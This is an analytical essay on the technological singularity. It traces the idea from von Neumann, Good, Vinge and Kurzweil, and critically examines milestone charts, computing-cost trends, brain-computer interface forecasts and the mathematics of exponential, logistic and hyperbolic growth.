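# The technological singularity: the argument from accelerating change and its reception in social theory

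## What the singularity means and how the argument runs

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that present ways of predicting and organising human life fail. A singularitarian believes that such a point is coming and, usually, that people should work towards it. The usual argument for this belief, the trajectory argument, is an inference from history: technology has been speeding up for a long time, it will continue to do so, and it will therefore reach a stage that nobody can foresee or manage by present means. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers developed the argument between the 1950s and the 2000s. Each altered it, and the word "singularity" now covers several claims that need different evidence.

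### The main statements

The term "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early electronic computing and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing the conversation, and his sentence gives no date and does not mention intelligent machines.

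In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving well, as 1/x does at zero. Von Neumann seems to have thought about history in similar terms. According to Ulam, von Neumann's wide knowledge of history led him to project the past forward by "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical term for extending a function beyond the region where it was originally defined. Most of the guesses he made this way about the Second World War came true, but the new calamity he thought extremely likely soon afterwards did not happen.

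In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the resulting feedback an intelligence explosion. His argument requires one machine of sufficient ability and does not depend on any historical trend.

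Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, combined von Neumann's word "singularity" with Good's idea of a machine more intelligent than humans. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In a passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that once humans create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". This concerned him partly as a writer, because an intelligible story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between. In a 2001 interview quoted in the same entry, Vinge said his idea differed slightly from von Neumann's. Von Neumann had thought that progress would become too advanced to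 comprehend, whereas Vinge thought the fundamental cause was the creation of something smarter than a human being. Other writers soon dropped the distinction. By 1989 a story in the magazine *Analog* described the singularity as a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up.

Vinge's fullest statement came ten years after the first. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said that a date before 2005 or after 2030 would surprise him. He listed four routes to it:

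- computers that "wake up" with superhuman intelligence;
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- interfaces so close that the human user becomes superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge argued that such minds would matter because of their speed. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. He also quoted Good, who had thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

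In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Fisher and Severini reduce Vinge's case to three drivers: a constant acceleration of technological progress, an eventual intelligence explosion, and the human desire for competitive advantage. The list is theirs, but all three drivers appear in Vinge's 1993 essay. Only competition was absent from his earlier *Omni* piece. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantage that outlawing such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

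The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger public. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He uses "singularity" to mean a fusion of human and machine intelligence. He derives it from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technology as a whole grows exponentially because a better method replaces each one that reaches its limits.

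### Moore's law

Vinge and Kurzweil both based their model of steady growth on the computer chip. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. The engineer Gordon Moore put the interval at one year in 1965 and at about two years in 1975.

Moore's original argument, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was about cost. Packing more components onto a circuit makes each one cheaper, until so many circuits come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, therefore, there is a number of components per circuit that minimizes the cost of each. In 1965 that number was about 50, and it had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason why the rate should not hold for at least ten more years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

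In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) examined what had driven the growth in components per chip. Annual doubling since the first planar transistor of 1959 implied a rise of about 65,000-fold, or sixteen doublings. Moore attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and a factor of about 32 to finer lines, which together make 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning mostly that designers wasted less of the chip's surface. That source was nearly used up, and he expected at most another factor of four from it. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

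Lengthening the doubling time from one year to two makes a larger difference than it seems. A quantity that starts at N₀ and doubles every T years reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T) after t years. Over a decade, it grows by a factor of 1,024 if it doubles every year, but only 32 if it doubles every two years. Moore reached the new figure by asking which causes had produced the growth and which of them would run out, then correcting the slope. His "law" describes what one industry achieved while each improvement paid for itself, and it does not guarantee a similar curve for technology in general.

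### Nine meanings of one word

Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature.

| Meaning | What it claims |
|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of further technology |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
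| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones |
| E. Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future unpredictable from present knowledge |
| F. Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance when posthumans or machines succeed humanity |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis changes the dynamics |
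| H. Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is the moment when it begins to slow |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite within a finite time |

Some of these meanings are similar and others are nearly opposite. Someone who uses the word for an inflexion point expects change to slow down afterwards, while someone who means accelerating change expects it to keep speeding up. Sandberg notes that infinite progress has few if any defenders. Yet because of the word "singularity", people have assumed that everyone who uses it predicts a mathematical infinity, and have dismissed the whole subject as physically impossible.

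Sandberg's three major groupings are accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon (the limit of prediction). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had already described them as separate schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder one. The core claim of accelerating change is that new technology speeds up further technological change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The bolder claim is that this growth follows smooth curves, which forecasters can use to date future inventions fairly precisely. For the intelligence explosion, the core claim is that minds able to improve minds create a positive feedback cycle. The bolder claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so the process rapidly reaches superintelligence. For the prediction horizon, the core claim is that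 smarter-than-human minds will make the future stranger than most science fiction. The bolder claim is that the future after their arrival is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what such a mind would do requires being as intelligent as it is.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support each other but the bolder ones conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. An intelligence explosion would make progress faster than the curve predicts, and if the strict limit on prediction holds, no one can forecast progress after those machines arrive. Kurzweil's two dates face the same difficulty, because his extrapolation continues for sixteen years after 2029, when he expects human-level machines.

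People still mix the meanings of "singularity". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and described the transition as part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. That is a claim about accelerating change, whereas the singularity in Vinge's sense depends on whether something smarter than a human being is now doing the inventing.

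Because the meanings differ, a critic can refute one without refuting another. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016), which defines the singularity as acceleration plus discontinuity plus superintelligence, gives the example of the physicist Eric Chaisson. Chaisson measures the rate at which energy flows through a system relative to its mass, and uses this quantity to trace evolution from galaxies through living things to aeroplanes. He accepts the acceleration, and accepts superintelligence as a next evolutionary step, but rejects the discontinuity. On a cosmic scale, he sees no reason to rank this step above the earlier emergence of other complex systems. If he is right, the singularity as a unique break in history (meaning F) loses its support. His argument does not count against accelerating change, which his measurements support. Nor does it count against the limit of prediction,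 since an event's cosmic rank does not affect whether people can predict what follows it.

### The trajectory argument in five steps

Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil wrote the argument out as a list, but between them they supply all of its parts:

1. Technological change has accelerated.
2. The growth follows a curve that forecasters can extend into the future.
3. New technologies take over as old ones reach their limits.
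4. Machine intelligence joins the loop and speeds up further invention.
5. The resulting technology transforms society, and society cannot stop the process.

Step 1 is a historical claim that can be tested by measurement. Step 2 is an induction from Step 1 that could fail even if Step 1 is true, because a record of acceleration is compatible with many curves, including some that flatten out next year. Step 3 is Kurzweil's answer to the objection that every individual technology eventually levels off. Step 4 explains why the future should differ in kind from two centuries of industrial growth. Step 5 moves from machines to people. It combines a claim about the technology's effects, that it would transform society, with a claim about politics, that nobody could stop it, and the two need different evidence.

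Accelerating change requires steps 1 to 3 but not machine intelligence, since faster progress in medicine or materials would count equally well. But growth at a steady percentage a year, however high, does not by itself make people unable to plan. To get from acceleration to a singularity, an advocate has to add the social transformation in step 5.

The intelligence explosion rests on step 4. Good assumed that the machine already exists, so his reasoning does not depend on the historical record. The earlier steps are needed to predict a date. Vinge, for example, relied on the hardware trend to place the event before 2030. If chip progress stalled, Good's machine might arrive much later or never, but this would not disprove the claim that such a machine, once built, could improve on itself.

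The limit of prediction has two forms. Von Neumann's, as Ulam reported it, requires continued acceleration (steps 1 and 2, and step 3 if single technologies level off) and the transformation in step 5. Vinge's requires a superhuman mind, reached by any of his four routes, that influences events, because one that affected nothing would leave human affairs as predictable as before. A self-improving loop would bring the limit sooner, but a single superhuman mind could be enough to create it. Vinge's form also restricts step 2, because anyone who accepts it must stop extending the curve at the point where that mind appears.

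The second half of step 5, the claim that society cannot stop the process, concerns how certain the singularity is and is not part of any of the three meanings.

### The strong and the weak version

Fisher and Severini distinguish a strong position, that a radical transformation is inevitable, from a weak one, that it is probable. These positions differ in degree of confidence, whereas Yudkowsky's core and bolder claims differ in content. Kurzweil is the clearest example of the strong position. He traces his law back to the first formation of chemical structures after the Big Bang and calls the singularity humanity's destiny. For the weak position, Fisher and Severini cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2009 named two conditions for what he calls posthumanity: current technological trends must continue indefinitely, and superintelligence must be feasible. Bostrom thought both conditions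 were likely but not certain.

The strong version carries a much heavier burden of proof. Its defender has to rule out every way a step could fail, including a physical limit, a war, a shortage of money or an effective ban. A defender of the weak version can accept that these are possible and argue only that they are unlikely. Even so, five likely steps do not always make a likely conclusion. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given the steps before it, the whole chain has a chance of about 59 per cent. At 80 per cent a step, the chance is about 33 per cent.

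Having alternative routes to the same step makes that step more likely, and Vinge cited the several routes to superhuman intelligence as a further reason for confidence. If four independent routes each had a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 76 per cent. Vinge's four routes are not independent, because by his own account three of them depend largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware progress would set back all three.

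Fisher and Severini count Vinge among the strong. This fits their report that in his 1983 piece he treated the outcome as more certain than the technical process that would lead to it. He is more guarded in his 1993 essay. Just before its best-known sentence, "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", he describes how it might fail to happen. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the hardware of the day could fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work that the trend required, and no machine would ever wake up. Vinge held the singularity to be inevitable only if it is possible, because competition would then prevent anyone from forbidding it.

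He later loosened the claim further. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, presented the singularity as one scenario among several and tied it to exponential hardware growth continuing "at least long enough to create our post-human successors". Two years later he gave a talk with the title *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

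## How the acceleration of technology is measured

Two kinds of evidence support the claim that technological change has sped up (step 1 of the trajectory argument). Some writers list the major events of history and measure the time between them. Others track a single quantity, above all the amount of computation that a dollar buys. A list can cover every field of technology, and even the history of life before it, but its compiler has to choose which events to include. Tracking one quantity avoids that choice but covers only one field.

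### Kurzweil's milestone chart

The best-known list of milestones is the one Kurzweil plotted in "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in *The Singularity Is Near*. The milestones range from the origin of life to the personal computer. According to *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, a page of sources on the book's website, the horizontal axis shows the number of years before the present and the vertical axis the number of years to the next event. In the main version both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, and Kurzweil concludes that evolution has accelerated continually, first in biology and then in technology.

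A line of this kind appears whenever each event is a fixed fraction as old as the one before it. Take events from 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago. The gaps between them are 400, 200 and 100 years, always half the age of the earlier event. In general, if an event happened T years ago and the next one rT years ago, the gap is G = (1 − r)T. Taking logarithms gives log G = log T + log(1 − r), which is a straight line with a slope of 1. Events at regular intervals would produce a horizontal line instead. No point on the chart can lie above the diagonal G = T, because every event on the list is in the past and the gap to the next event therefore can't be larger than T.

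The chart therefore requires roughly the same number of events in each tenfold stretch of time. This is easy to check with dates published by Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose data Kurzweil used for two further charts. The table counts the 25 events in a list that Modis drew up himself in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). An event on the border between two rows is counted in the row for the older period.

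| Years ago | Events | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 billion | 2 | Big Bang; first stars |
| 1 to 10 billion | 3 | Planets; first life; multicellular life |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 2 | Cambrian explosion; mammals |
| 10 to 100 million | 2 | Primates; orangutans |
| 1 to 10 million | 3 | Hominids; stone tools; speech |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 2 | Fire; modern humans |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 2 | Rock art; agriculture |
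| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 | Writing and the wheel; Greek democracy; Christianity |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4 | Gunpowder; Renaissance; Industrial Revolution; modern physics |
| 10 to 100 | 1 | DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy |
| Under 10 | 1 | Internet and human genome |

Nearly every row has two, three or four events. History may really have sped up tenfold each time the time left before the present shrank tenfold, but an author who tries to mention a few important events at every timescale, from the cosmic to the recent, will produce the same pattern.

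Modis began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, but critics objected that the choice could be biased. He then searched for other people's lists and found twelve, including ones from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. With his own list added, he had 302 dates. He sorted them into time intervals that grow longer towards the past, each chosen to contain a single cluster of dates. The peaks of the clusters became 28 "canonical" milestones.

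His graphs of these milestones show rising "complexity", but he did not measure complexity separately from their dates. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all his milestones were about equally important. The complexity each one adds is then a constant divided by the time until the next, so it rises wherever the dates are closer together, whatever the reason.

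### How a steady history can seem to accelerate

In a hypothetical town, one notable event has occurred every ten years for many centuries. A chronicler writing the town's history in 2000 knows the recent events well, and the further back he goes, the fewer events he considers worth including. He keeps those from 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 years ago.

| Event he keeps (years ago) | Years to the next event he keeps | Events he leaves out in between |
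|---|---|---|
| 640 | 320 | 31 |
| 320 | 160 | 15 |
| 160 | 80 | 7 |
| 80 | 40 | 3 |
| 40 | 20 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |

Events in the town happened at a constant rate, yet the gaps between those on the chronicler's list shrink from 320 years to 10, and on logarithmic axes the points lie exactly on a line. A chronicler who chose events the same way in 1500 would have kept those of 1420, 1460, 1480 and 1490 and concluded that history was approaching a climax in her own day. The chronicler of 2000 omits all four, because his list has nothing between 1360 and 1680.

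Soon after Kurzweil's book came out, a blogger who already agreed with him about intelligent machines found the same weakness in his chart. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he complained that the chart stopped about 30 years before the present. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart.

Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a log-log plot. He wrote that the plot was meant only to show that a phenomenon had accelerated in the past, and that a forecast needs a chart with an ordinary time axis. He is right that a logarithmic axis of years before the present can never reach the future. But the blogger had extended the line only to the previous month, not into the future. If the line described how often major inventions occur, it should have held for the 1980s and 1990s too.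 It failed there because the chart measures time backwards from the date it is drawn, so the expected gap between inventions one month before that date is always only days.

Changing the date from which events are counted back also changes the shape of the chart. Modis reanalysed a list by Richard Coren, who wrote a book on evolution as the growth of information. Coren had counted his latest events back from the year 2140, so digital computing, dated to 1945, was 195 years old. Counted from 2000, it would be 55 years old and appear elsewhere on the chart.

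Authors also decide what counts as a single event. Modis groups DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik into one milestone, dated 50 years before he wrote, but lists Christianity separately from the milestone that contains Greek democracy and the Buddha. Splitting the mid-century group into its parts would have cut the gaps there to a few years and made the acceleration look far steeper, while merging the printing press with the steam engine would have made it look gentler. An author who sees a regular pattern emerging can keep regrouping events until they fit, because no rule governs how to group them.

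Modis's later work shows how much depends on which events are counted as milestones. In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* about twenty years later, he reported that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His preferred curve, which levels off, put the next one around 2033, and he suggested that it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he already counts AI as the latest milestone, comparable to the Internet, and he keeps it on the list in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026). Someone else could have counted smartphones or gene editing as milestones in the years before 2018 that he left empty, so his test of the exponential trend is no more reliable than his choice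 of milestones.

### Whether the lists are independent

In response to the charge that the acceleration depends on his own choice of events, Kurzweil wrote that fifteen lists from different sources, plotted on a single graph, show the same trend with some scatter. If fifteen people with different interests chose their events separately and still agreed, personal taste would be a poor explanation for the trend.

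Most of the fifteen lists came from Modis's collection, where they overlap less than their number suggests. The Britannica list covers the history of life and has no entries after the arrival of modern humans. Two others consist mostly of fossil apes and human ancestors. Modis found that only Sagan's, of the twelve outside lists, covered the twentieth century, and he added his own partly to fill that gap. He admits that the other twelve influenced his list to some extent. Each of his milestones from the last hundred years rests on a single entry. The lists therefore agree mainly on biology and early humans, and their agreement is weakest on modern technology, where it matters most to the trajectory argument.

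Sagan's list compresses the history of the universe into one calendar year, in which a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. From roughly 570 million to 40 million years ago, his events are about 40 million years apart, or one per day. Over the last 5,000 years, they are roughly 500 years apart, or one per second. As Modis noticed, Sagan seems to have filled in the calendar unit by unit. The list shows no acceleration within either period because the format fixed the spacing.

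The dates are less certain than the smooth charts suggest. Modis assigned the exact years himself for several of the lists, including those of Sagan, the museum and the biochemist Paul Boyer. He left out Boyer's last two milestones, in which humans devastate the environment and then disappear, as futuristic. One list dates the invention of writing to 40,000 years ago, while others date it to 5,000 years ago. Dates for the control of fire range from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago. The charts' axis spans ten powers of ten, so even the eightfold difference in the dates for writing takes up less than a tenth of it.

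A series compiled in Moscow provides better evidence of independence. The physicist Alexander Panov compiled it at almost the same time as Modis compiled a similar one in Geneva. Korotayev, who corresponded with both, reports in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* that neither knew of the other's work and that they used entirely different sources. He found that simple and very similar equations fit both series almost perfectly. He used Modis's dates instead of those in Kurzweil's own chart because he could not reconstruct Kurzweil's. Kurzweil's website names dozens of articles and reference books from which he took his events, but gives no rule for choosing them.

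Panov's work makes it unlikely that one man invented the pattern, but it does not remove the bias that comes from looking back from the same point in time. Two chroniclers in the same town in 2000 could use different archives and never meet, yet both remember the twentieth century better than the fourteenth. Korotayev's equation for the Modis series implies that the gap to the next event is about half the time left before 2029. The imaginary chronicler chose his events by nearly the same rule, with the zero point a few decades earlier. Such a rule would produce a close fit across billions of years whether the pattern came from history or from memory.

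Lists drawn up at other times would be a better test. If scholars in 1700 or 1900 had chosen milestones by the same criteria and found that the gaps between them stopped shrinking well before their own day, selection would be a weaker explanation. Even without such lists, the charts support a coarse version of step 1. Early humans used similar stone tools for hundreds of thousands of years, and gaps in the record could not plausibly hide a series of inventions like the steam engine from that period. But the charts cannot establish that technology changed faster between 1970 and 2000 than between 1870 and 1900.

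### The grandmother's lifetime

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks the pace of technological change has dropped in this recent period. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he compared his own life with his grandmother's. She was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, and she saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. In 1924 she became one of the first people in her neighbourhood to own a car. Over her lifetime child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent.

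Nordmann, born in 1956, grants that computing and the contraceptive pill changed his world profoundly, but he saw men walk on the moon "with little to come of it", and the new biotechnology and nanotechnology had not affected his life at all. He was too gloomy about medicine when he wrote that deaths from cancer and stroke continued practically unabated. In the United States, the age-adjusted death rate from stroke fell by more than half between 1970 and 2008.

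Nordmann's comparison is another list that an author chose, and readers of his article answered it with long lists of their own, running from pocket calculators to satellite navigation. Child mortality is a better measure than a count of inventions because it records something that happened to people, but it cannot fall below zero. If 200 children in every thousand die and the number falls by 80 per cent, 160 more survive. A second fall of 80 per cent, from 40 to 8, saves only 32. Medicine could keep improving at the same proportional rate while its effect on a typical family became much smaller. Nordmann's case is therefore strong against the claim that technology changes lives ever faster, but weaker against the claim that technology itself improves ever faster.

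In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton argued that most histories of technology are histories of novelty, and that dating technologies by when they were widely used, rather than when they were invented, gives a different chronology. Steam power, usually associated with the Industrial Revolution, was more important in 1900 than in 1800. The German army of the Second World War, famous for its tanks and rockets, relied on huge numbers of horses. Edgerton also held that a technology's importance depends on how much better it is than the next best alternative, since people without it would usually have used something else.

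On Modis's list, the steam engine is part of a single point, 225 years before he wrote. If it were dated by its use, it would span two centuries and overlap with electricity, the car and the transistor, so no single number could give the time to the next event. The gaps on the chart are meaningful only if each technology gives way to the next. Edgerton's approach undermines that assumption, but it does not show that change has slowed.

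Kurzweil does have some evidence about use in the time that communication technologies take to reach a mass public, which has shortened from the telephone to the mobile phone and the Web. This is a fairer measure than the date of an invention. But it covers only communication technologies, and the later ones had an advantage because mobile phones and the Web reached people who already had electricity and, for the most part, telephone lines. It also measures only how fast people adopt a new technology, not how long they keep using the old one.

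### Computation per dollar

A series that tracks a single quantity avoids most of these problems, because a calculation per second is the same unit in 1950 and in 2020. Kurzweil's main series tracks how many calculations per second 1,000 dollars buys, from mechanical calculators at the start of the twentieth century through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. It extends Moore's observation about chips to machines without chips.

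A quantity that doubles every two years grows by larger and larger amounts, but its percentage growth rate does not accelerate, because its doubling time stays the same. In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil claimed that the doubling time of computer speed per unit cost had shortened, from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the time he wrote. He called this pattern double exponential growth, meaning that the rate of growth itself grows.

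Later figures for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI systems run, do not continue the pattern. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) examined 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that computation per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate it grows by a factor of 256 in 20 years, compared with about a million if it doubled every year. The growth is still exponential and very fast compared with other industries, but its doubling time lies between those Kurzweil gave for the periods before and after 1950.

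The measured rate of progress in computing depends partly on what counts as a calculation. AI chips now do much of their work with shorter, less precise numbers, and they can perform several times as many operations per second this way as at the older precision. A data series that switches to the shorter numbers therefore shows faster progress. This gain speeds up the training of neural networks but does not help a weather model that needs the longer numbers. Purchase price is also only part of the cost of computing, and the costs of electricity, memory and the connections between chips have followed slower trends.

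Even a perfect series for computation per dollar would not measure what people do with the computation. A processor that is a thousand times faster does not let someone write a letter a thousand times faster. Nordmann gives the example of the "lab on a chip", which takes many more measurements from one drop of blood than older tests could. He argues that doctors already have more physiological data than they can use, and that more measurements will not help much until biologists understand diseases better. The length of task an AI model can complete comes closer to measuring usefulness, but it also covers only one kind of technology. Computation per dollar does not measure progress in housebuilding or in air travel, where airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s.

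### From 2 bits a minute to the speed of speech

Nordmann's main example of careless extrapolation was the brain-computer interface, a device that lets a person send signals to a computer using only brain activity. In 2002 people could transmit 2 bits a minute. By 2006 they could transmit 40, which he equates with five letters. The argument was that if this rate of improvement continued, such devices would be as fast as speech by 2020.

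Neither linear nor exponential growth from the two figures leads to the forecast date of 2020. Conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, which is some 6,400 bits at Nordmann's eight bits to a letter and five letters to a word. If the speed had kept rising by the same amount each year, it would have reached 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about four words. If it had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would have passed the speed of conversation around 2013 and reached 1.4 million bits a minute in 2020. Two data points allow either curve, and the forecast falls between them.

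In 2021 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported an implant that let a paralysed man type 90 characters a minute by imagining handwriting. Two years later the same group decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute in a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of motor neurone disease. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got about one word in four wrong. Also in 2023, a team in San Francisco reached 78 words a minute with a similar error rate. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis reported an implant that decoded words with about 97 per cent accuracy, but their participant used it at only about 32 words a minute.

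Nordmann was therefore closer to being right about the date. Three years after the devices were supposed to match speech, the fastest ran at about half the speed of speech and made many mistakes. But progress was much faster than a straight-line projection would suggest. By his conversion, 62 words a minute is about 2,500 bits a minute, about 60 times the 2006 speed, or one doubling roughly every three years. That was slower than between 2002 and 2006, when the speed doubled about every eleven months.

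He was also partly wrong about the obstacle. He argued that sending each bit takes great concentration, and that engineers could not remove this burden without knowing much more about how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain. Newer implants avoid the problem by recording the commands that the brain sends to the hand or mouth when a person tries to write or speak. Software trained on many examples turns those commands into text, so engineers did not need to learn how the brain represents particular thoughts. No one could have predicted this change of method, or its date, by extrapolating from the 2002 and 2006 numbers.

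## How a growth curve yields a date

Nordmann's figures for 2002 and 2006 gave such different forecasts because many curves fit the same two points. Step 2 of the trajectory argument, the claim that technological growth follows a curve that forecasters can extend into the future, also involves choosing a curve, but over centuries or millennia. Whether there is a date to forecast depends on the curve. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a date given by its equation. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so a forecaster has to decide what level counts as a singularity and calculate when the curve gets there. A logistic curve flattens out, perhaps before it reaches any such level.

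### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

In the equations below, X is the growing quantity, X₀ is its starting value, t is the elapsed time, dX/dt is the rate at which X grows, and g is a positive constant.

In exponential growth, the speed is proportional to the size:

dX/dt = gX, so X = X₀e^(gt)

A quantity that grows at a constant annual rate g doubles about every 0.69/g years, whatever its size. At 7 per cent a year, it doubles roughly every ten years.

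Logistic growth adds a ceiling, K:

dX/dt = gX(1 − X/K), so X = K / (1 + (K/X₀ − 1)e^(−gt))

While X is far below K, the term in brackets is almost 1 and the growth is almost exponential. As X approaches K, the term approaches zero and growth stops. The table follows two quantities that start at 1, one of which has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Doubling periods | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
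| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five periods the two curves differ by 3 per cent, which is less than the error in most historical data. A forecaster at that stage could not tell which one the quantity was following, let alone calculate the ceiling.

In hyperbolic growth, the speed is proportional to the square of the size:

dX/dt = gX², so X = 1 / (g(t* − t))

As t approaches t*, the denominator approaches zero and X grows without limit.

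All of these except the logistic curve belong to one family, which Sandberg uses to compare models of the singularity:

dX/dt = gX^φ

The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly the growth rate of X depends on the size of X. To double, X has to grow by an amount equal to X, and it grows at a rate proportional to X^φ. The time this takes is therefore proportional to X/X^φ, or X^(1−φ). Each time X doubles, the next doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the last. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes 100 years.

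| φ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until X is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 per cent longer | Never |
| 1 | The same | Never |
| 1.1 | 7 per cent shorter | About 1,490 years |
| 1.5 | 29 per cent shorter | About 340 years |
| 2 | Half as long | 200 years |

Reaching infinity takes infinitely many doublings. When φ is 1 or less, each takes at least as long as the one before, so the total time has no limit. When φ is greater than 1, the times shrink by a constant factor and their sum is finite, as 100 + 50 + 25 + ... adds up to 200. The general solution for φ above 1 is

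X = [X₀^(1−φ) − (φ − 1)gt]^(−1/(φ−1))

The expression in square brackets reaches zero, and X reaches infinity, when t = X₀^(1−φ) / ((φ − 1)g).

Even smaller differences between equations can determine whether growth has an end date. Sandberg cites a model by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which growth is slightly faster than proportional, dX/dt = X(1 + log X). In this model X grows double exponentially but always remains finite. If the logarithm is squared, X becomes infinite at a finite date. No historical series is accurate enough to distinguish these two equations, so the choice between them has to come from a theory of what drives the growth.

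### Kurzweil's twenty years of progress

Kurzweil's curves stay finite at every date. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that growth rates "remain finite" throughout the singularity, and that it would look like a rupture only to people with today's limited minds. In his basic model, better computers add to knowledge about building computers, and that knowledge improves computers in proportion, which is the case φ = 1. He then added spending on computers that grows exponentially, independently of the knowledge, which gives a double exponential. Sandberg points out that if the spending also rose in response to the growing knowledge, φ would exceed 1 and the model would reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil considered such an exponent in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge and found it hard to justify. He also thought infinite information too unlikely to accept.

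Kurzweil dated his predictions by projecting when $1,000 would buy a given amount of computing. He estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that $1,000 would buy this much computing around 2023, and enough to match all human brains together around 2049. In 2023, $1,000 spent on graphics cards bought about 4 × 10¹³ operations per second at ordinary precision, a few hundred times less than he expected. Counting operations on the shorter numbers that AI systems use reduces the gap to a factor of several dozen. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found that computing per dollar doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, closing a 400-fold gap would take about 22 years.

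The threshold is also uncertain. If the brain does ten times as much computing as Kurzweil estimated, the date comes 3.3 doublings later. That is about three years if computing per dollar doubles annually, and about eight at the slower rate. Because the growth is exponential, the date is fairly insensitive to errors in the threshold but much more sensitive to errors in the doubling time.

His claims about progress as a whole are harder to interpret. In *Reinventing humanity*, an article for the magazine *The Futurist*, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that the rate of technological innovation doubles every decade. He concluded that the twentieth century had achieved only about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He expected people to make another "20 years" of progress in 14 years "and then do the same again in only seven years".

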